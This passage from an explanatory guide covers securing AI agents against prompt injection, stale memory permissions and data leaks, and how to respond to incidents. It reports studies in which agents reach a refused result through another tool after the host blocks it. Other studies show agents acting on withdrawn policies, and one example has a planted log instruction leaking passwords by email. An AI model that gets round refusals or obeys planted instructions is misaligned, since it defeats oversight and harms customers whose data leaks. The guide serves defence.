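| No troubleshooting advice after any failure | 18% | 34% |
| No troubleshooting advice after refusals | 18% | 82% |
| The same, and the host blocks the refused result for the rest of the session | 0% | 82% |

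Removing the advice from refusals has almost no downside, because the host can distinguish a refusal from a fault. The remaining 18% came from agents that found the other route on their own. To stop these agents, the host records each result it has refused and blocks any later call that would produce it.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because it follows from the design whenever the host can recognise the forbidden result, and the researchers had written a test for that result in every scenario. A company has to write its own tests, which is fairly easy for "no file may enter this folder" and much harder for "no customer may learn our supplier's prices". The researchers also wrote a rule for the vendor folder that covered every tool able to write there. No file got in during 60 runs, although the agents kept trying.

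An assessor can apply the same idea to the inventory. The assessor should note beside each control the result it is meant to prevent, then ask an engineer which of the agent's other tools could produce that result.

### Old permissions in the agent's memory

An agent that keeps notes between conversations may remember a rule after the organisation has withdrawn it. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it for the record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops agents from acting on the fact. They loaded each memory system with a withdrawn policy, such as a rule that staff could read full card numbers aloud, and its replacement. They then asked an ordinary question on the subject.

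Two of the five systems returned the withdrawn policy along with its replacement, and ranked the old one first. One of them, mem0, did so only because the researchers had switched off a filter that is on by default. The researchers then gave the results to nine models, and in five of the nine scenarios they added a written rule forbidding the unsafe action. The agents still took that action in 116 of 900 runs. They never took it when a filter in code removed withdrawn policies before the agents read anything.

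The total of 116 runs makes written rules look less reliable than they are, because 83 of those runs came from a single scenario about deleting backups. That scenario's rule was the only one with an exception, and its old policy was the only one that claimed to take precedence. In the other four scenarios, the agents broke the rule in 4.6% of runs, which is still too often for something like a bank transfer.

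Other defences helped less. Across all nine scenarios, agents acted on the old policy in 43.1% of runs with no added defence. An instruction to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, probably because nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated. With a filter on the agent's chosen action, agents still acted on the old policy in 18.1% of runs, even though the researchers had given the filter the text of the withdrawn policies.

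The filter in code works only if the memory system has recorded the withdrawal and makes that record available to other software. When the researchers stated a policy change in ordinary prose, as an employee might, three of the systems recorded it in none of the nine scenarios. Zep recorded it in six but did not make that record available to other software. It is safer to keep permissions out of the agent's memory and have software look up the current rule each time.

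### Keeping private data away from strangers' text

A planted instruction can usually cause a leak only if the agent reads the attacker's text, has access to something private and can send data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack. David C relays a rule from a social media discussion that when an agent reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to what that person is entitled to. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what that stranger is allowed to do.

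The shop could split its support agent in two. The first agent reads incoming emails and gift messages, has no access to the order database, and fills in a short form with an order number and a problem chosen from a list. The second agent opens the order and never sees the original text. A message planted in an email can still make the first agent choose the wrong problem, but it can't reach the agent that handles customer records.

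Separation makes agents considerably less useful. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the person who proposed one fix conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Many people want an assistant because it can read a message from outside, look up something private and write back. Separation also fails if the form has a free-text box, because the attacker's words can pass through it, so designers should use fixed choices and numbers where they can.

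This defence works best against leaks, and it also helps against unauthorised account changes that start with a planted message. It does nothing about a customer who lies in the chat window or a user who wants the agent to write something forbidden.

### Tracking where data came from

When one agent has to do everything, software can track the sensitive data it handles. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose that software label sensitive data when the agent reads it and block any tool call that would send labelled data to a destination not permitted to receive it. The labels must persist across sessions, or the agent could leak sensitive data it had saved to memory in an earlier session.

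In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. An attacker has planted an instruction in a log file, and the agent follows it by adding the program's settings, including passwords, to the report. A list of approved recipients wouldn't help, because the user asked for an email to that teammate. With tracking, the software would label the passwords as secret when the agent opened the settings file. The report would inherit the label because it contains the passwords, and the mail tool would block the email.

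Deciding what inherits a label is difficult. A model that has read a password could repeat it, reword it or ignore it, and ordinary software can't tell which words in the next email depend on it. Labelling everything the agent writes afterwards is safe but restrictive. Liu tested session-wide limits and found that they stopped leaks only by also refusing unrelated work.

Liu had more success with sealed reads, in which an agent that asks for a confidential file receives a reference number instead of the text. The agent can pass the number to another tool, and the software checks the file's label before handing over the contents. In Liu's tests, this blocked every leak through the references without disrupting other work. The method fails if the agent has already seen the text some other way, and it doesn't work for tasks such as summarising, where the agent must read the file.

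Qu and colleagues also reviewed existing defences and found that none covered everything. They rated CaMeL highest for controlling data flow. CaMeL works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so nothing the agent reads later can add a step. But planted text can still sway the agent's judgement, for example by flattering a research paper the agent has to review. The team rated the defences by studying their designs and did not test them with attacks.

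### Asking a person before an irreversible act

Some actions are hard to undo, such as deleting records, paying a new supplier or handing an account to a new email address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring human approval for these, and say the system's designers or operators should decide when approval is needed. If the agent decides, an attacker can try to persuade it that approval isn't needed. The agencies also say that any request to delete logs should be held until a person has reviewed it.

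A user's approval should not let an agent do something the user has no permission to do. In Liu's example, a user is allowed to read a calendar note. The agent receives outside text containing an instruction to forward a secret, a confirmation box appears, and the user clicks yes. The software should still refuse, because the user had no right to send that secret to anyone. Each approval should also work only once and only for the exact request the user saw.

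The main drawback of these checks is the staff time they take. If the shop changed 300 email addresses a day and each proper check took a minute, somebody would spend five hours a day on them. That person would soon start approving changes without checking them, and the control would fail without anyone noticing. It also fails if the approver sees only the agent's account of what it is about to do, which may be wrong. The approval screen should show the real recipient, amount and attachments, taken from the tool call.

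Making the action reversible often takes less work. When a customer asks to change their email address, the shop could notify the old address and wait three days before the new one takes effect. The wait would annoy honest customers, but an account owner who still reads the old mailbox could stop a theft without help from staff.

Approval is most useful against unauthorized access and leaks by email. It can also catch forbidden content before publication, if the approver reads the text. It isn't practical for every sentence the agent writes in a chat.

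### Training and filtering the model

Training can make a model less likely to obey planted instructions, and filters can catch some attacks before the model reads them. Both make all three outcomes less likely, but neither limits the damage when an attack gets through.

Gavish says Google keeps these defences current for its Workspace assistant by collecting new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variations on each attack, retrains its filters on some and tests the filters on the rest. It can also block a new attack by changing a setting, without waiting for retraining. Gavish says injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". He reports that training has made Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions without making it less efficient, but he gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell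 how much risk remains.

David C advises being wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tried several content filters for coding agents but dropped them from the final system, judging them too immature and too burdensome to run.

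Filters also block legitimate work. In tests by Lian and colleagues, the reviewing model blocked 88% of the calls it checked after real faults, even though its instructions allowed agents to switch tools in that situation. The model was old and small, and a better one might block fewer legitimate calls. An organisation should still measure how many legitimate requests a filter blocks before relying on it.

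### Why forbidden content needs different defences

Access rules control who may open something that already exists, so they can't prevent a model from writing forbidden content. The person asking may also be a genuine customer using the agent in a permitted way, and a request for a scam letter needs the same permissions as a request for a thank-you letter.

Classifiers and account monitoring, which developers already use against forbidden content, therefore matter more here than permissions do. A classifier can assess the text itself, but often can't detect how someone will use it. Monitoring covers what the same account does over days or weeks. A reviewer can't infer anything from one request for a sympathetic message to a lonely person, but two thousand such requests from one account in an afternoon look like fraud. Repeated refusals, each followed by a slightly different story, are another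 useful sign.

The shop needs its own monitoring even if the model's developer also watches for misuse. The developer may see all the shop's traffic under a single key, with no way to tell which customer made a request. The shop knows its customers but can't see what they do elsewhere. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no outside company watching for misuse.

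Both methods have drawbacks. Monitoring requires people or software to examine customers' conversations, including private ones, and it tends to detect misuse late, as Anthropic's bans showed. Classifiers block some legitimate requests from nurses, chemists and security staff.

Permissions can still reduce the harm somewhat. The shop can limit how many messages an account sends in an hour, remove tools for running code or making images, and stop the agent from writing to anyone except the customer in the conversation. The agent could still write a scam letter under these restrictions, but it couldn't send one in the shop's name.

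### What official bodies advise

Government agencies broadly agree that organisations have to live with some risk of manipulation. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance from six agencies on 1 May 2026. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that no product can remove the risk and emphasises safeguards outside the model most. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added advice on live monitoring, alerts and ways to halt an agent.

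The joint guidance is sound but hard to apply because it lists more than a hundred practices in no order of priority, from short-lived credentials to cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. A small company could work through the list for a year and still leave the most dangerous permission in place, so it makes sense to start with the inventory.

The United States has no detailed federal standard for agents yet. In January 2026 the government asked for public comment on agent security, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) referred readers to general documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including a catalogue of attacks on machine learning and a framework for managing AI risk. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report that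 respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents, though this is the respondents' opinion rather than NIST's advice.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls, to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, it plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. By 20 October 2026 it had published a concept paper and an outline covering predictive AI, but the project page listed no draft for agents. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not machines smarter than people, because an executive order replaced the older term in federal usage.

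OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, has published a top ten for agents. The risks include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges. Gore matched half the list to available defences for coding agents. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, was relevant to three risks: tool misuse, privilege abuse and unexpected code execution. The half Gore left out includes one risk that applies only to agents with long-term memory and another that applies only to agents that talk to each other, so a company with either kind of agent should not treat a sandbox as enough.

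### Stopping the agent and cutting off access

An agent may still fail, so the organisation should know beforehand who can switch it off at any hour. That person should disable the agent's tools from outside the model. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because a misled agent may ignore the instruction, and queued jobs or other agents may continue its work. The chat window can stay open to show a notice and a phone number.

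Anyone responding to a failure should save the conversations, the agent's memory, the documents it read and the logs before deleting or restarting anything. Investigators will need them, and a restart can destroy the only copy of the text that caused the failure.

The organisation should next cancel the agent's own keys, any other credentials it could read, and any login sessions and reset links that are still valid. It should also look for things the intruder may have added or changed, such as a new user, a mail forwarding rule or a recovery address. If the shop replaces its agent's key but leaves the thief's email address on a stolen account, the thief can request another password.

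The agent's memory needs the same attention, because a planted note or false approval can survive a change of keys and mislead the agent again after relaunch. If the failure produced forbidden content, there may be nothing to cancel, but the organisation can still block the account, tell the model's developer, and warn anyone who received the material.

### Finding out what the attacker reached

The inventory immediately shows the worst case, because an attacker using the agent could reach only what the agent could reach, unless they also stole credentials that opened more. Logs can narrow this down only if they contain the right information.

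Logs of a manipulated agent often look normal because the agent used its own permissions. In the agencies' purchasing-agent example, the attacker's payments appear in the records as approvals by a trusted agent, which delays detection. Lian and colleagues describe another misleading pattern: a refusal, then a permitted call, then a message that the task succeeded. Each line is accurate, so an investigator has to compare them to see that the permitted call did what the host had just refused to do.

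The log needs to record who made each request, which record the tool actually opened, who received anything the agent sent, and what text the agent had read beforehand. Suppose the shop's log shows only that the agent opened 200 orders last night, which might be normal. If it also records which customer was logged in each time, a simple search can show that none of those orders belonged to the person asking.

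David C suggests considering logs of the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also advises watching for failed calls, because an attacker usually needs several attempts to succeed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents be unable to alter logs, and that operators compare an agent's reports with independent records. Liu's systems give every attempt its own number, so nobody can mistake the record of an earlier, legitimate call for evidence about a later one.

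Full logs are expensive to keep, and they contain a lot of private data, so they need protection too. But without them, the organisation may have to assume that the attacker took all the data they could reach, and tell every customer so.

### Telling regulators and the people affected

Organisations often have to report a data breach by law before they have finished investigating it. Under Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may send further details later. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the organisation to tell them as well, without undue delay. Britain's version of the regulation has the same 72-hour limit. The European Commission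 proposed lengthening the EU deadline in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text.

The regulation's definition of a breach covers unauthorised access, alteration and loss as well as disclosure. An account takeover can therefore count even if nobody knows what the intruder read, and so can an accidental leak. A company that runs an agent on behalf of customers must tell them about a breach without undue delay, because the customers usually have the duty to report it.

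The United States has no single breach-reporting rule for all private companies. Every state has its own law, with different deadlines and definitions, which is why Meta filed notices with individual states. Health providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy rules must tell patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of unsecured records. Companies listed on a stock exchange must generally disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. An organisation should ask a lawyer which rules apply before it launches the agent, because a 72-hour deadline leaves little time to find out after a breach.

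A useful breach notice describes what the attacker could have seen or changed and what the recipient can do about it. A notice that mentions only "an issue with our AI assistant" doesn't help a customer whose home address has leaked. Someone in danger from a former partner may need a phone call well before the legal deadline for notification.

### Repairing the check before relaunch

The organisation should repair the control that failed, as Meta promised to do before relaunching its support tool, and not just block the wording that got past it. An engineer can then repeat the direct test from the inventory on every route to the same action, and the agent isn't ready if any route still works.

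The testers should then repeat the original attack and variations of it many times through the agent, because a model can refuse a request once and accept it later. They should also run ordinary tasks to check that the repair hasn't made the agent useless, which could lead staff to work around it.

Sometimes the shop can't check a claim in code, as when customers say they have lost their old mailbox. The shop can send those cases to a person, ask for other proof, or accept that some customers will have to open a new account. Whichever it chooses, the shop should bring the agent back with fewer permissions than before and restore the others one at a time, as the logs show that the agent handles each one properly.
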